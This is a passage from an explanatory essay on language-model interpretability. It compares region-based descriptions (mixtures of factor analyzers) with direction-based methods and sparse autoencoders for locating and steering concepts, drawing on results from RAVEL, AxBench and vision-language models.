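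When Shafran and colleagues used only the MFA's centroids in Gemma, accuracy on RAVEL hardly changed (86%, 64% and 59%), but accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80% to 39%. Gemma thus seems to represent a city's continent by which region the activation is in, and an answer's position by variation within a region.

Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyzer for the whole space, which has loadings but only one region. It matched the full MFA on RAVEL, so the continent can be described equally well there as a choice among regions or as movement along a few global directions. On multiple choice, the single analyzer reached only about 35% in both models. They take this as evidence that complex tasks need local structure, but the single analyzer probably failed because it had at most 50 directions. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 78% and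 74%. DAS, which came first by a wide margin, uses global directions as well.

### Steering towards a place

Steering with a direction adds the same vector to every activation. Shafran and colleagues instead move each activation part of the way to a centroid:

new x = (1 − α) · x + α · μ_k

An activation far from the centroid moves further than one nearby, and the spread of the activations shrinks to 1 − α times its original value. In the terms of Rodríguez and colleagues, this is a transport to a target distribution with no spread.

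The models continued "I think that" while being steered towards 250 randomly chosen centroids or features per layer. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the best of 15 steering strengths was kept for each centroid or feature. The MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though it did poorly at layer 8 in Llama. The MFA also scored higher than the difference in means in most settings. It scored lower than plain prompting and ReFT-r1, a method that trains a single direction on labelled examples both to detect a concept and to produce it.

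How a vector is used to steer matters as much as the vector itself. When Shafran and colleagues added centroids to activations instead of moving activations towards them, the mean score in one Gemma layer fell from 0.24 to 0.12. SAE features scored slightly better with adding (0.20) than with moving towards them (0.18). This fits the idea of centroids as places and features as directions. Both centroids and SAE features usually steer badly, since even the means of 0.24 and 0.20 are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

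Each method also had its own list of concepts. An MFA component for film genres may be easier to express in a short continuation than an SAE feature for a particular punctuation habit. Testing both methods on the same concepts would show how much of the MFA's lead comes from its list. That lead came from higher concept scores, while the MFA's text was somewhat less fluent, with ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 in Gemma compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAEs.

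### Regions shared by pictures and text

In *Through the LENS* (August 2026), Kachko, Lapid and colleagues extended the method to models that process both pictures and text. They trained MFAs with 8,192 components on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using equal numbers of image patches and text tokens from captioned pictures. They called a component mixed if neither kind of input made up 80% of its members. One mixed component in Qwen contained image patches of polar bears and words for them.

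In LLaVA, the number of mixed components rose from 0 in layer 8 to 55 in layer 16 and 472 in layer 29. Qwen had 464 in layer 9, 61 in layer 18 and 128 in layer 27. Kachko and colleagues connect this difference with the models' designs, since LLaVA receives visual information only at its input, while Qwen also receives it in several early layers. Even at the peak, fewer than 6% of components were mixed, so most were specific to pictures or to text.

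Steering the image positions of LLaVA's layer 8 towards the MFA's visual centroids scored 1.31, compared with 0.23 for an SAE made for such models and 0.09 for the difference in means. The last comparison is unfair, because Kachko and colleagues computed the difference in means from sentences and then applied it to image patches. When they steered text positions towards text concepts in layer 16, where the sentences are a better match, the MFA still scored about twice as high as the difference in means (0.81 compared with 0.41). In late layers the MFA became unreliable, and the difference in means often did better on text concepts.

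Human ratings are consistent with this, though they cover only 20 outputs per method. The median rating was 1.64 for the MFA, 1.43 for prompting, 0.31 for the SAE and 0.30 for the difference in means. Prompting scored slightly higher than the MFA in LLaVA and much lower in Qwen.

Kachko and colleagues also tested whether the components describe pictures and words in similar terms. They represented each input by its responsibilities and local coordinates, then used cosine similarity to match pictures of 1,000 kinds of object with pictures of their written names. In Qwen's layer 27, the correct match ranked first 48.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the original activations and 0.1% by chance. In LLaVA, the rate stayed below 5%. The gain in Qwen shows that the components reveal similarities that cosine similarity between the original activations misses, but standardising the neurons might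 have revealed some of them too.

### SAEs against simple baselines

SAEs have turned out to be easy to beat at steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the descriptions of SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that express each concept. They trained the supervised methods on 72 texts with the concept and 72 without. The detection test included hard cases that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about bank loans when the concept is river banks. For steering, a language model rated whether the response expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

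Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that use activations, ReFT-r1 came close to both. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that probes on SAE features beat ordinary probes on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

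These results are compatible with representing concepts as directions, since the difference in means and ReFT-r1 each use a single direction per concept. The benchmark shows that labelled examples lead to better directions than an SAE finds without them. It also puts SAEs at a disadvantage when the description of a feature is wrong, because the supervised methods learn the concept in the description, while the SAE is still tested on a feature that responds to something else.

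In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs on this ground. They relabelled the features of Gemma-2-9B's SAEs using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they counted how many of a post's tokens activated it and looked for the tag that best matched the posts whose count was above some threshold. They scored each match with a version of F1 corrected for how common the tag is. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best pairs, and chose a steering strength for each.

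SAEs with these labels performed almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. The pipeline also worked on a layer that had not been used to develop it. In a further test, SAEs could be used for steering whether they had few or many features active at once, so Wu and colleagues' poor results with SAEs are more likely due to bad labels than to too many active features.

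This only partly vindicates SAEs, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. They selected the 50 pairs partly for their expected effect on the output, whereas AxBench used 500 concepts without such selection. A good score for the best features shows that SAEs contain some effective directions, but not that a typical feature is effective. Their method also needs tagged posts, and someone with tagged posts could compute the difference in means directly. SAEs keep an advantage mainly when one set of features has to cover many concepts, or when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

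### Choosing between a direction and a region

A direction is the better choice for a concept that comes in degrees and combines freely with others, such as a text's formality. It needs one vector, and AxBench suggests that 72 positive and 72 negative examples are enough to find a useful one. Trained directions have the stronger record so far for detecting or producing a known concept when labels are available. ReFT-r1 beat the MFA at steering, and DAS beat the MFA on six of the eight localisation tasks.

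Regions are more useful when there are no labels and the question is which kinds of input a layer groups together. They also suit categories whose members form several clumps or vary in ways peculiar to that category. A region can show that an input belongs to no known category, if one checks the density as well as the responsibilities. When Shafran and colleagues compared different starting points, they measured how fast training converged, how well the model fitted the data and how far apart the centroids ended up, but they didn't check whether training found the same regions. So one can't assume that a particular region would reappear after retraining, especially since many SAE features don't.

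For a concept with labels, computing the difference in means separately in several kinds of text can help to decide whether a single direction describes it. For example, one can compare singular and plural nouns in recipes, news reports and computer manuals. If the cosines between the resulting directions are near 1, a single direction describes the concept throughout. If the direction is (1, 0) in recipes and (0, 1) in news reports, their average captures only 71% of the gap in each, so the concept needs a local description. Sampling noise also lowers these cosines, so the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the recipes serves as a reference. If it is no higher than the cosine between recipes and news reports, there are too few examples to tell.
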